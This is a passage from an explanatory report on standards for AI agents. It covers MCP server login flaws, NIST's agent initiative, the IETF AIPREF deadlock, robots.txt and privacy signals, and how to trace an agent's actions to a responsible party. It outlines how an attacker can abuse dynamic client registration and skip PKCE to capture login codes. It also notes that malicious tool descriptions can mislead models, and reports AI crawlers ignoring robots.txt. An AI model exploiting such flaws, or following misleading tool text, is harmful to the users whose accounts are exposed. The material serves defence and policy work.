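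*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 servers that work this way. On 114 of them, anyone could register any return address. An attacker could register their own address, then send the office manager a link to D's real sign-in page. She would approve what looked like a normal request, and the page would send the code to the attacker. Including servers that accepted made-up application identities, 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in client registration. All 119 had at least one security flaw.

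The 96.6% applies only to the servers Zhou and colleagues tested, not to MCP servers in general. They found 7,973 live servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth and 1,118 offered dynamic registration. They removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well be better run. The servers outside the test weren't necessarily safer, since 40.55% of the 7,973 required no login at all. Most of the no-login servers the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

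Dynamic registration had been too demanding for developers who knew little about login security. In November 2025, MCP chose a less demanding replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents. The application's publisher posts a file at a web address it controls. The file lists the permitted return addresses, and its web address identifies the application. A server reads the file and sends codes only to the listed addresses.

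MCP kept dynamic registration as a fallback so that older applications and servers could still connect. This makes the new method easy to add, but it also removes much of the reason to add it, because an attacker can use the old method on any server that accepts both. A developer can make a server safer by turning the old method off, but that shuts out every application that hasn't switched. The developer would lose 10% of the server's use if applications with the new method accounted for 90% of it, and 80% if they accounted for only 20%. In the meantime, a developer can keep dynamic registration and restrict the return addresses it accepts, which Zhou and colleagues also recommend.

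Changes of this kind become harder to make as more servers appear. The fix Anthropic rejected in April 2026 concerned servers that run on a user's own machine. MCP's standard software passes the command in the configuration file straight to the operating system, so anyone who can alter the file may be able to run any program. The security firm OX Security proposed that applications launch only verified servers. Bucknall and colleagues note that this would have broken the way every existing local server starts, and that each publisher would have needed to issue a new description file. Anthropic's view is that applications should protect the file themselves. Whether or not that is right, the change would have been far easier to make in MCP's first months.

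### Adoption on paper

A server can support a safeguard without requiring it. MCP requires applications to use PKCE, which prevents someone who has stolen only the one-time code from using it. The application generates a secret for each login, sends a scrambled version at the start, and must produce the original when it exchanges the code. But on 81 of the 119 servers, Zhou and colleagues could leave PKCE out of the request or switch to a version without the scrambling. They cite an earlier test of login services on the wider web, in which the same approach worked against 43% of those that supported PKCE.

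The safeguard can also be missing from a later step in a delegation chain. In 81 of the 119 cases, though not all the same ones, the server logged in to another service on the user's behalf. Twelve servers required PKCE from the application but left it out of their own request to the next service, which a customer who tested only the first login would not have noticed.

The surest way to find out whether a server only claims to follow a standard is to send it a request that breaks the rule and see whether it refuses. A published statement of support, a certificate or a current version number can't replace that test. For example, a server that supports MCP's July 2026 revision may still send codes to an attacker.

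It also helps to check whether those who are supposed to act on a standard do so. A domain's DNSSEC signature doesn't protect a user whose network never checks it. Similarly, a publisher may label a tool as destructive, but an application may read the label and still call the tool without asking the user. A tester could check for this by offering the application a harmless tool labeled "destructive" and seeing whether it asks first.

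### Lowering the threshold for agents

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a counterpart for MCP to each change that helped HTTPS spread. Developers could get free, automated tools to scan and certify their servers. MCP's official software kits could warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server. Large companies and government agencies could require verification for critical servers.

The scanning tools are partly ready. The detector that Zhou and colleagues built raised 379 alerts, of which 325 were real flaws and 54 were false alarms. That is good for research, but a public service with the same error rate would wrongly accuse a developer in about one of every seven alerts. Some flaws also need a person to check what the sign-in page tells the user. A free service would therefore need staff to review disputed results, or it would lose the trust of the developers it was meant to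 help.

Warnings could do harm if they came too early. Today most servers would trigger one, as most web pages would have in Chrome in 2015. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this danger consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit it by sending people login prompts until they approve one without thinking, and an agent that asks for approval too often can get its user into the same habit. It would be better to make verification cheap, wait until most widely used servers have it, and then warn about the rest.

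Agents have an advantage over the early web because a few AI companies make the most widely used applications, so a decision by one of them can change *x* a lot in a day. OpenAI did this for MCP itself when it adopted the protocol from its rival Anthropic in March 2025. The IETF's January post on agent communications argues that standards designed by many companies usually spread further than those designed by one. MCP is a partial exception, because Anthropic designed it alone but it became the leading protocol with the support of several large competitors. A new safeguard will probably need similar support.

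### What NIST has produced

NIST, which writes much of the technical guidance that US federal agencies follow, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards and keeping the United States influential in international bodies; supporting open-source protocols; and funding research on agent security and identity. The guidelines are to be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

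So far the initiative has mostly collected and sorted advice. It began with two requests for comments, one on security and one on identity. In May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that security worries hold back their adoption. Commenters wanted the government to give practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

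NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, made the identity request in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Its questions included what information an agent's identity must contain and how existing standards would need to change. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a conference talk in November. The notice also describes a planned project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and obtain permission. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments but still asks for views on whether a demonstration is the best approach.

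Some related work is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts on agent identity. The initiative hasn't stalled, and ten months is not long for a standards agency. But in that time, MCP's July revision came out, and tens of thousands of servers joined its registry without any NIST guidance written specifically for them.

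NIST can't order companies to do anything, but it maintains a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to apply to their own systems. It proposes versions of this catalogue for single AI agents and for groups of agents. These versions could turn voluntary advice into a condition of selling to the government.

### What public purchasers could require

The repairs that Zhou and colleagues propose, together with the practices NIST recommends, would make a workable set of conditions:

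- A server that reaches user accounts requires a login.
- It refuses login requests that leave out PKCE.
- It never sends a login code to an address that the application's publisher hasn't listed.
- Its sign-in page shows the user where the code will go.
- Each agent has its own credentials, which expire quickly and cover only its task, and never uses an employee's password.

A purchaser can check the first four with trial requests and the last by inspecting the supplier's records. The checks need repeating after updates.

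Conditions like these work better after the cost has fallen. Suppose government customers account for 8% of a market and require their suppliers to adopt a standard. If adoption costs 30 units, the requirement leaves adoption 22 percentage points below the threshold, and other companies have no reason to follow. If it costs 5 units, the same requirement takes adoption past the threshold.

They would also have to cover more than the company that signs the contract. If a government department bought company A's assistant, A could meet every condition itself and still connect the department to the small developer's server, which might not meet them. The contract could make A responsible for any server its product connects to by default. A might then drop small developers who couldn't prove that they complied, which is another reason to provide free testing first. These conditions also wouldn't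 have prevented the 40 ticket purchases, because every login in that chain could have been secure.

### The case against early mandates

An early requirement can force people to keep using a design after its creators have found a better one. If a government had required its suppliers to use MCP's March 2025 login method that spring, they would still have been building dynamic registration into new products in November, when the project chose something better. Some problems have no sound solution to require yet. For example, researchers have no reliable way to stop a malicious tool description from misleading a model. Bucknall and colleagues stress that outside pressure can spread a safeguard only after someone has defined it and put it in the specification.

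Waiting can also create more work, because somebody may later have to change each new server added to MCP's fast-growing registry. HTTPS took about 20 years to become normal, although its technology was ready at the start.

Much of the conflict disappears if the requirement states a result and leaves the method open. For example, "A server sends login codes only to addresses that the application's publisher has approved" would have been a good rule in March 2025 and would still be one now, because developers could have met it then with carefully restricted dynamic registration and could meet it today with the newer method. But two servers may satisfy the rule in incompatible ways, so the protocol's maintainers still have to settle on a common format.

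The age of a safeguard can also help purchasers decide whether to require it. PKCE dates from 2015 and its weaknesses are well understood, so purchasers have little to gain by waiting to require it. Methods for passing limited permissions from one agent to the next are much newer, and NIST describes several of the relevant specifications as still developing. Purchasers could pay for trials of these methods without making them compulsory.

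Requirements should also expire unless someone renews them. With a two-year limit, American officials would have had to review their OSI purchasing rule in 1992, three years before they dropped it.

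## Breaking deadlock when participants cannot agree

Nobody can require a safeguard until someone has defined it, and a standards group can fail to define one even when all its members think the subject is important. The IETF's AI Preferences group (AIPREF) has spent almost two years working on a few terms that websites could use to tell AI companies what they may do with a page, and it has missed its deadline twice.

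### Two kinds of disagreement

Suppose two travel companies use different date formats. Each would save money if the other switched, but would rather switch itself than have no common format. They disagree in good faith about which format to use, and every month of delay costs them both money, so one of them eventually gives way.

It is different when one side does better with no rule at all. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

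| Outcome | Value to a search company | Value to a publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 2 |
| Sites can refuse AI training | 11 | 4 |
| Sites can refuse AI training and AI-written answers | 4 | 9 |

The company gains a little from the first rule, perhaps because it avoids some lawsuits, but loses 6 from the second. Under rough consensus, it can delay the second rule without openly opposing it if it keeps raising objections that take time to answer, and it gets the value of "no rule" until the discussion ends.

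Participants accept a rule when they are better off with it than without it. When someone refuses, the others can change the rule, change what happens if no rule is agreed, or go ahead without that participant.

The two kinds of dispute are hard to tell apart from outside because both consist of technical objections, and an objection may be correct even if the person making it profits from delay. One rough test is to ask objectors for wording they would accept. People who want a rule can usually suggest some. But preferring no rule isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, because some people sincerely believe a particular rule would do harm.

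### The file that crawlers chose to obey

AIPREF builds on robots.txt, a convention that the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed in 1994. Search engines collect pages with crawlers, programs that follow links from site to site. A site owner can post a robots.txt text file that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site they should stay out of. The file can't block crawlers, but the large search engines obeyed it for decades before the IETF published it as a standard in 2022.

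Robots.txt worked because websites and search engines both gained. Search engines sent visitors to the sites they crawled, and a crawler that misbehaved risked losing access. Nobody had to settle difficult definitions either, because the file only covers which pages a crawler fetches and doesn't cover what its owner does with them later.

AI companies fetch pages to train models or to write answers. A person who reads the answer may never visit the site, so these companies have less reason to cooperate. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University studied 130 self-identified bots over 40 days and varied the robots.txt instructions. Bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. TollBit estimated that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 3.3% of their requests in late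 2024 and in about 13% by the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem because it helps publishers charge AI companies for access, and some of those requests are disputed. Perplexity, an AI search company, tells site owners that it generally ignores the file when a user has asked for a page.

A more recent figure, the share of crawler requests that are for robots.txt, doesn't measure compliance, because a crawler can read the file once a day and obey it for thousands of pages. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 per property per day.

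### How AIPREF lost its agreement

The IETF chartered its *AI Preferences (aipref)* group on 7 January 2025 with an original deadline of 31 August, according to the group's history page. The group was to write two documents, one defining a vocabulary of uses that a site could allow or refuse, and the other explaining how to attach those preferences to content, for example through robots.txt. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, traces the effort partly to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to follow machine-readable preferences.

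In July the group still planned to submit its work in August, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Open Future (2026), a think tank that drafted the original vocabulary, recorded that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus that summer. The two remaining questions were whether to have one category that covered all the others and whether to add a category for inference, the use of a finished model.

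In September the chairs issued a last call, the final chance to object before a group sends a document up for approval. Several participants objected to the whole approach. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), they pointed out that AI is a technique and not a purpose, so refusing "AI" was rather like refusing the programming language Python. Because search engines use AI throughout, a site that refused AI might also drop out of search results.

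The IETF moved both deadlines to August 2026. *AI Preferences Zürich* (2025), the IETF chairs' slides for a meeting in autumn 2025, said that the last call had failed. Many people had joined since the spring, when the group seemed close to agreement, and the chairs admitted they hadn't seen how strong the disagreements were. They asked whether the charter was still achievable and whether the group could deliver just a preference about training.

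Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes how the group then switched from categories based on a system's inputs to categories based on its outputs. But in November, according to the AI-generated notes in the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), the group was effectively "back to square one". It failed to agree on a catch-all category called "automated processing", which the chairs expected to remove.

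By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms and was aiming for a "minimum viable product", according to minutes from the IETF (2026). Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, complained that people made progress at meetings but little between meetings.

Even the narrower terms kept changing. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) recorded a strong preference in the room for a broad definition of AI training that covered machine learning in general. But the September draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) covers only generative models, which produce text, images or other content. The draft includes a warning that its contents don't reflect consensus.

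| Term | What supporters want | Main objection | September 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated processing | One setting for every use, including unforeseen ones | It would also cover screen readers, archives and research | Left out |
| AI training | A way to keep pages out of models | A broad version would cover spam filters | Included, for generative models |
| AI use | A way to keep pages out of AI-written answers | It is too broad, and users may supply pages themselves | Included, heavily disputed |
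| Search | Links and short excerpts without AI summaries | Search engines train and use AI to rank pages | Included, mostly agreed |

### The publishers' case and the open-access case

Publishers care most about "AI use". In April, some argued that crawling for AI answers was replacing search traffic and sending far fewer readers to small sites. They also feared for their reputations, because an AI system may combine several sites' instructions into a "Frankenstein recipe" and credit it to one of them. Nate Hake, who runs a small site, called the issue central to the future of the web, according to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026).

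A preference that covers only training doesn't help such publishers much. A company that runs both a search engine and an AI answer service can require sites to allow their content in AI answers in order to keep their search listings, which few sites can do without.

Open-access advocates base their case on the public's interest in using what is already public. Writing for EFF, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access helps journalists, researchers and watchdog groups report news and investigate discrimination. EFF understands publishers' fears about lost income and overloaded servers, but objects to giving site owners a veto over so many uses. Lila Bailey warned the group in November that a broad category might affect captioning and text-to-speech tools. Another participant added that people with disabilities mostly rely on general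 commercial products, whose makers might drop a useful feature rather than work out when a preference applied to it.

Keller and Thomson's draft lets each recipient decide whether to follow a preference, which is meant to reassure both sides but satisfies neither. Publishers gain little from optional preferences, and the draft's wording won't necessarily protect a library if a government makes preferences binding. Participants disagreed in November about whether European regulators would treat the result as binding, which helps explain why they fought so hard over definitions for a voluntary signal.

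Both sides therefore include people who might prefer no rule to the proposed one. EFF says that it and its allies have resisted some of the IETF proposals they consider most dangerous. Search companies have a financial reason to resist a rule on AI answers, but their technical point is sound, because a search engine can't rank a page well without processing it.

### The signal that four companies announced

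AIPREF also missed its second deadline. By the test used for the other internet bodies, the group has stalled, but it is still working. The IETF mailing list shows an October meeting, an agenda for a November meeting in San Francisco and a poll about a meeting in February 2027. Cooper reports that participants have provisionally agreed on most of the search definition and are close to agreement on training.

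On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted his own draft. It lets a site name a purpose in robots.txt where it would normally name a crawler, so a single entry can refuse training by every participating company. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft would begin on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI promised to start within months, and Anthropic had begun work but gave no date.

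The IETF has not endorsed Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which has no formal standing according to its status page. Cooper thinks this may not matter, because a signal that the largest companies obey can become the standard in practice. She also notes that the proposal lacks a simple way for sites to allow search but refuse training, which two of the companies, with almost the whole web search market between them, could have offered.

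The omission fits the invented numbers above, in which the company gains from a rule on training but loses from one on answers. It could also be innocent, because training was among the terms closest to agreement and anyone who wanted quick results would have started there.

Publishers have responded coolly to the signal. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, told Abu-Fadel it was "window dressing" because the four companies haven't promised to stop buying material that others scraped. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, objects that the companies backed the draft before the IETF had reviewed it. Meta has not committed to the signal.

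### Do Not Track

W3C spent more than seven years on a similar signal, Do Not Track. It was a single digit that a browser sent with each page request to ask websites and advertisers not to track the user. W3C set up a group in September 2011 to define the signal and how sites should respond to it. The prospects were good at first, as the US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed the idea, and in February 2012 the main American advertising alliance promised to honour the signal by the end of the year.

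The members could not agree on what tracking meant. Advertisers were willing to stop showing targeted advertisements but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to stop. The two sides also disagreed about how thoroughly companies had to remove identifying details from data before storing it.

In May 2012, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers could tolerate a setting that a minority of users turned on, but not one that was already on in a popular browser. They argued that a default wasn't a user's choice and refused to honour it. In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' proposal on data. The alliance left that September, and lost little by leaving because Congress had passed no law.

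The group carried on without it and published a nearly final specification in 2015, including a definition of tracking. Few sites followed the specification. A site could ignore the signal, and the user had no easy way to tell. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but they could lawfully disclose that they did not respond.

W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had deployed the signal and no others seemed likely to. Apple soon removed the setting from its Safari browser because the unusual signal could help trackers tell one user from another. Unlike AIPREF so far, the group did reach a decision, but its work stalled because those who had to carry out the decision didn't.

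### The same signal with a law behind it

In 2020 a group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers introduced Global Privacy Control (GPC). Technically, it is almost the same as Do Not Track, since the browser sends a single digit with each request. But California's privacy law gives residents a right to stop businesses from selling their personal data, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat the GPC signal as a request to stop.

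The law did two things that W3C's group could not. It defined the practice that users refuse by sending the signal, so advertisers and advocates didn't have to agree on what "tracking" meant, and it made ignoring the signal costly.

California began enforcing this slowly. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the attorney general's claims, including that it had ignored GPC. The state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million in September 2025 over failures that also involved the signal. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, partly because it had applied some users' GPC requests only to the device that sent them, not their whole account.

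Penalties of this size are small for large companies, and many sites still don't comply. Sebastian Zimmeck, one of the signal's creators, and colleagues tested 11,708 websites in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025). Fewer than half of the sites whose response they could read had opted the user out. This is poor compliance with a legal duty, but much better than Do Not Track achieved. The signal may also reach more people soon, because California will require browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

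### Five ways out and what each costs

A group can narrow its scope to the terms that nobody loses by accepting. AIPREF did this when it dropped "automated processing", and Kelley's draft is narrower still, covering only training. But the narrow version may omit the issue people came to settle. It can also make the omitted terms harder to win, because companies that have conceded something on training face less pressure over AI answers. A group that narrows its scope should therefore publish a date for taking up what it left out.

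One way to break a deadlock is to set a deadline with a default outcome that takes effect if participants still disagree. The IETF's AIPREF working group had deadlines but no default. When August 2025 passed, the IETF changed the date, and those who preferred no rule lost nothing. A default gives them a reason to negotiate only if they dislike it. European copyright law, for example, lets companies mine published works that they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the rights, so a company that wants to train on those works loses little by waiting. Choosing the default therefore decides a good part of the dispute, and whoever chooses it needs the authority to do so.

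A legislator or regulator can create a duty to honour the signal. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave publishers part of what AIPREF had not given them. According to Search Engine Journal, the day the CMA opened a consultation in January 2026, Google said it was "exploring" ways for sites to opt out of AI features in search, and by March it was "developing" them. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that by June the CMA had imposed a binding requirement and Google was testing the controls.

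That took about five months, but the CMA dealt with one company over which it already had special powers. A duty that covers thousands of companies is slower to enforce, as California found. It also applies only within its jurisdiction unless companies choose to follow it everywhere. A badly drafted duty would make EFF's worries about archives and accessibility more serious.

Dissatisfied members can write a rival standard. In 2004, Apple, Mozilla and Opera started their own group to develop HTML, the language of web pages, because they disliked W3C's direction. Browser makers implemented the new group's version, and in 2019 W3C agreed to leave the main HTML standard to it. The rival broke the deadlock because its founders made browsers. Publishers can also write a rival standard, and some have supported one that covers AI answers, but it achieves little if AI companies ignore it. Writing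 a rival standard therefore moves the decision to whoever controls the widely used products.

Finally, the organisation can close the group. This gives those who preferred no rule what they wanted, at least for the time being. But keeping the group open can also do harm, because companies may cite it as a reason for legislators to wait. W3C kept the Do Not Track group open for more than five years after the advertisers left. If it had closed the group in 2013 and published a list of the unresolved definitions, legislators would have known sooner what they had to decide.

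### Whom does an agent serve?

Suppose a standards group tries to agree on what an agent must disclose about the person or organisation it serves. In the travel example, company D wants to know who is buying so that it can detect fraud and avoid selling non-refundable tickets to someone who only wants a hold. The consulting firm doesn't want D to learn that it needs 40 seats for the same meeting, because D might raise the price.

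Some of the disagreement would be in good faith, because "whom it serves" could mean the office manager who typed the request, the firm that pays, the travellers, or company A, which runs the assistant. Others might do better with no rule. A large travel seller can already demand whatever information it likes and refuse agents that don't provide it. A company that makes agents may prefer that sellers mistake them for human visitors. The small developer has neither advantage and would benefit from almost any common rule.

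The group should start by requiring the two disclosures that are hardest to object to: a statement that software is acting, and a reference number that leads to someone who will answer for it. The number need not reveal the customer's name. The group can leave out budgets and purchase histories, and require names only where a transaction needs them, as an airline ticket does. This leaves D's suspicion of fraud partly unanswered, so the group should set a date to return to it.

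It could then allow nine months for everything else, with a default that agents disclose only those two facts. The default would favour buyers and give sellers a reason to propose specific additions. A standards group can't stop D from refusing agents that disclose so little, but a protocol's maintainers can build the default into their software kits, and many developers would leave it unchanged. Sellers would probably object as strongly as advertisers did to Microsoft's default, so the maintainers should announce the default before the talks begin.

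A legal duty makes the most sense for purchases, where someone stands to lose money. The law could define "on whose behalf" and require a working reference for any binding order, while still letting people compare prices anonymously. If the talks failed before such a law passed, A and a few other large companies would probably publish their own format. Small developers would then have to follow it, though they could still press for the AAIF to take it over and give them a right of appeal.

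If the group couldn't agree even on the two facts after one extension, it should close and publish the competing definitions. If it did agree, D would receive a reference number with each order, but the number would help D only if the companies along the delegation chain had kept records linking it to a real person or organisation.

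## Tracing an agent's actions to a responsible person or company

If company D investigates one of the 40 ticket orders, it has four questions to answer, and the answer to each may be a different party.

1. Which program sent the order? The small developer's tool server did.
2. Who runs that program? The developer does, perhaps on rented computers.
3. Who authorised the purchase? The office manager asked for something and A's assistant turned it into 40 requests, but she would deny that she authorised a purchase.
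4. Who will answer for it next year? Nobody can be sure, because by then the developer may have closed the business and A may have sold its assistant to another company.

Attribution means establishing which person or organisation is responsible for an agent's action. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. For other purposes, such as managing traffic, a service may need different information or none. Engineers mostly design credentials to help a service decide whether to accept an incoming request, and for that the service usually needs to know only which program sent the request or who runs that program.

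### The public record of domain owners

WHOIS, a public directory of domain name holders, is the internet's longest-running attempt to keep a lasting record of who is responsible. It began in 1982 as a directory of ARPANET's users, so that engineers could phone whoever was in charge of a faulty machine. ICANN's contracts later required registrars, the companies that sell domain names, to collect each buyer's name, postal address, email address and phone number and show them to anyone who asked. Police, trademark lawyers and security researchers came to depend on it.

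Much of the directory was wrong. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2005 that 2.31 million domain names, or 5.14% of those it studied, had obviously false contact data, such as a phone number made up of nines. In 2010 NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, checked a sample of records to confirm that the owners existed and could be reached, and only 23% passed in full. Registrars had little reason to check, since a customer with a false name paid the same fee. Even honest owners had a reason to give false details, because spammers and stalkers could read the directory.

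Other owners paid a proxy service, which registered the name as its own and passed on messages. ICANN's registrar contract sensibly requires a holder who lets someone else use a name to accept liability for harm from its wrongful use, unless the holder identifies the user within seven days of receiving reasonable evidence of that harm. A proxy service that keeps its customer's identity secret past that deadline therefore accepts liability for the harm.

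The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, was hard to reconcile with publishing people's home addresses. ICANN had known the date for two years but adopted emergency rules only eight days before it. The rules let registrars hide the contact details of every domain owner, including companies and owners outside Europe. Interisle, a consulting firm, estimated in 2021 that the share of general domains whose owners the public couldn't identify had risen from 24% to 86.5%. Only about 11.5% of the domains might have belonged to individuals whom the GDPR protects.

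Domain owners no longer had to pay a proxy service to keep their home address private. They also became harder to warn, since a researcher who finds malicious code on a charity's website may now have only a web form to write to. Investigators used to take the email address behind one fraudulent site and search for every other domain its owner had registered, which they can't do by requesting one record at a time. In a 2021 survey of more than 270 investigators by two anti-abuse industry groups, most reported that the change had impeded their work. It is less clear whether crime increased. The security firm Recorded Future found no rise in spam in the first 90 days, but spam volume is a poor measure of how many culprits investigators can identify.

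ICANN could adopt emergency rules for a year at most, but work on a replacement stalled, and an interim policy kept the substance of those rules in force until August 2025. The new policy requires registrars to acknowledge a proper request for hidden data within two business days and answer it within 30 days, though they may refuse it. In ICANN's trial of a central request service, which began in 2023, registrars granted only a minority of requests. A European directive is stricter. It sets a 72-hour deadline and requires the publication of data that isn't personal, such as a company's name. Even 72 hours is too slow to stop a fraudulent site that collects passwords for an afternoon.

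In January 2025, ICANN replaced WHOIS with the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) as the standard source of registration data for generic top-level domains. RDAP can show more to a police officer who logs in than to an anonymous visitor. But a registrar still has to decide who may see more, and the protocol doesn't check whether the registrant gave a real name.

### What a signed request proves

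Several proposed identifiers for agents are web addresses, so they share the weaknesses of domain records. One comes from Web Bot Auth, an IETF group that wants to help websites recognise automated visitors. Today, crawlers usually give their name in a line of text that anyone can copy.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests to websites. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, so the site can fetch the public key and check the signature. Operators can change keys without losing their reputation because sites tie it to the address rather than the key.

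A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and set up another. To find out who controls the address, a site would have to look up the domain's owner, and RDAP would probably return a record with the owner's name removed.

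The group's IETF charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes identifying the user behind an agent. It also excludes interfaces between agents, so it wouldn't cover the tool server's message to D's agent, but it would cover a visit by A's assistant to D's public website.

The IETF approved that charter in October 2025, with a finished specification due in April 2026. At a meeting that November, according to IETF minutes (2025), Eric Rescorla and others asked the group to define its use cases first. Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could post someone else's public key at their own address. The current draft recommends that publishers sign their list of keys to show they hold the matching private keys. The draft became a working-group document only on 1 September 2026, so the group missed its April date.

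### Program identity, permission and audit

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF group that works on identity credentials for software. Each running program, or workload, gets an identifier and a credential that it can prove it holds. The identifier is unique within a trust domain, a set of systems under common rules, often those of one company. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as a kind of workload and recommends credentials that expire quickly, to limit what a thief can do with a stolen one.

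This identifies the program well, and usually its operator too if the receiver knows who runs the trust domain. It works less well when an agent starts sub-agents. According to IETF notes from WIMSE's July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use their parent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the parent.

Most of WIMSE's main documents were close to a last call in July, and the editors of two hoped to finish by November. The agent draft was still a private proposal then, though it had a good deal of support. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) now lists it as work within the group.

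OAuth, the login standard that many tool servers use, comes closest to showing who authorised an action. Its access tokens can name both the agent and the person it acts for, but they usually record permission in broad terms, such as "book travel". The office manager had given the assistant that permission, and the token wouldn't show that she wanted only a hold this time.

People have used OAuth for well over a decade, but its extensions for agents are unsettled. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes a series of meetings this autumn at which the OAuth group questioned some of its long-standing assumptions. There are many competing proposals, including two unrelated ones that are both called AAuth. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, points out that existing methods suit delegation within a single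 trust domain over a few steps, whereas agents may pass authority between organisations repeatedly.

A proposed group called AUDIT would connect the separate logs of what agents do. Kühlewind (2026) argues in the session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, that existing logs each capture one part of what happened and offer no common way to link what a user wanted to the permissions that agents passed along and the actions that followed. Under the draft charter that Birkholz (2026) circulated in May, the group would define a shared format for audit records and ways to carry them between companies, but others would decide what companies must record.

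The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, according to the request's history. The supporters got their session in San Francisco in November, but AUDIT was still only a proposal then. Its architecture document, which the IETF lists, was an individual draft with no official standing in September.

| Mechanism | Which program acted? | Who runs it? | Who authorised the act? | Who will answer next year? |
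|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, as the holder of a key | Only a web address | No | No |
| WIMSE | Yes, within a trust domain | Usually | No | No |
| OAuth | Usually | Sometimes | Yes, in broad terms | No |
| AUDIT (proposed) | Would record it | Would record it | Would record it | No |

### The travel request through four services

The ticket request passed through A's assistant, B's model, the developer's tool server and D's agent. C's registry supplied only the listing. Kasselman and colleagues say that each audit record should, at a minimum, identify the agent, the person or system it acts for, the tool it used, the action and whether it was allowed. It should also include the time, a number linking related records, any risk assessment and any later withdrawal of access.

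That wouldn't be enough to explain the tickets. Even if all of those entries were correct, an investigator would just see an authorised agent making 40 authorised purchases. The records also need to show what each service received and passed on.

| Service | What its record must contain | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| A's assistant | The office manager's instruction, the spending limit, a task number and the 40 requests it sent | What she asked for, and the fact that the 40 purchases were one task |
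| B's model | The model version, the text it received and the tool calls it returned | Whether the model or A's software chose the "reserve" tool, unless A kept the same text |
| The developer's server | The software version, each request it received and sent, and the reason for any difference | Where the preference for the lowest fare came from |
| D's agent | The order it received, the sender's identifier, the fare conditions and the tickets it issued | Whether D received an order to hold seats or to buy them |

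Neighbouring records can partly replace a missing one. If the developer kept no records, A's would show requests without a fare preference and D's would show requests with one. An investigator could tell that the preference was added somewhere between A and D, but not whether it came from a new default, a mistake or an intruder. If A kept no records either, the investigator could trace D's orders back only as far as the tool server, and the travellers' names would be the only clue to the customer.

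Gaps in the records become more likely as chains get longer. If each service has a 90% chance of keeping a usable record, independently of the others, all the services in a chain of four will have one 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In a chain of eight, the figure is 43%.

The records also need to share a task number. Companies already attach such numbers to requests inside their own systems, but Brian Trammell warned at the July session on agent communication that this works only in closed environments. In the travel example, the developer's server would have to copy A's number into every request it sent to D, and D would have to keep it.

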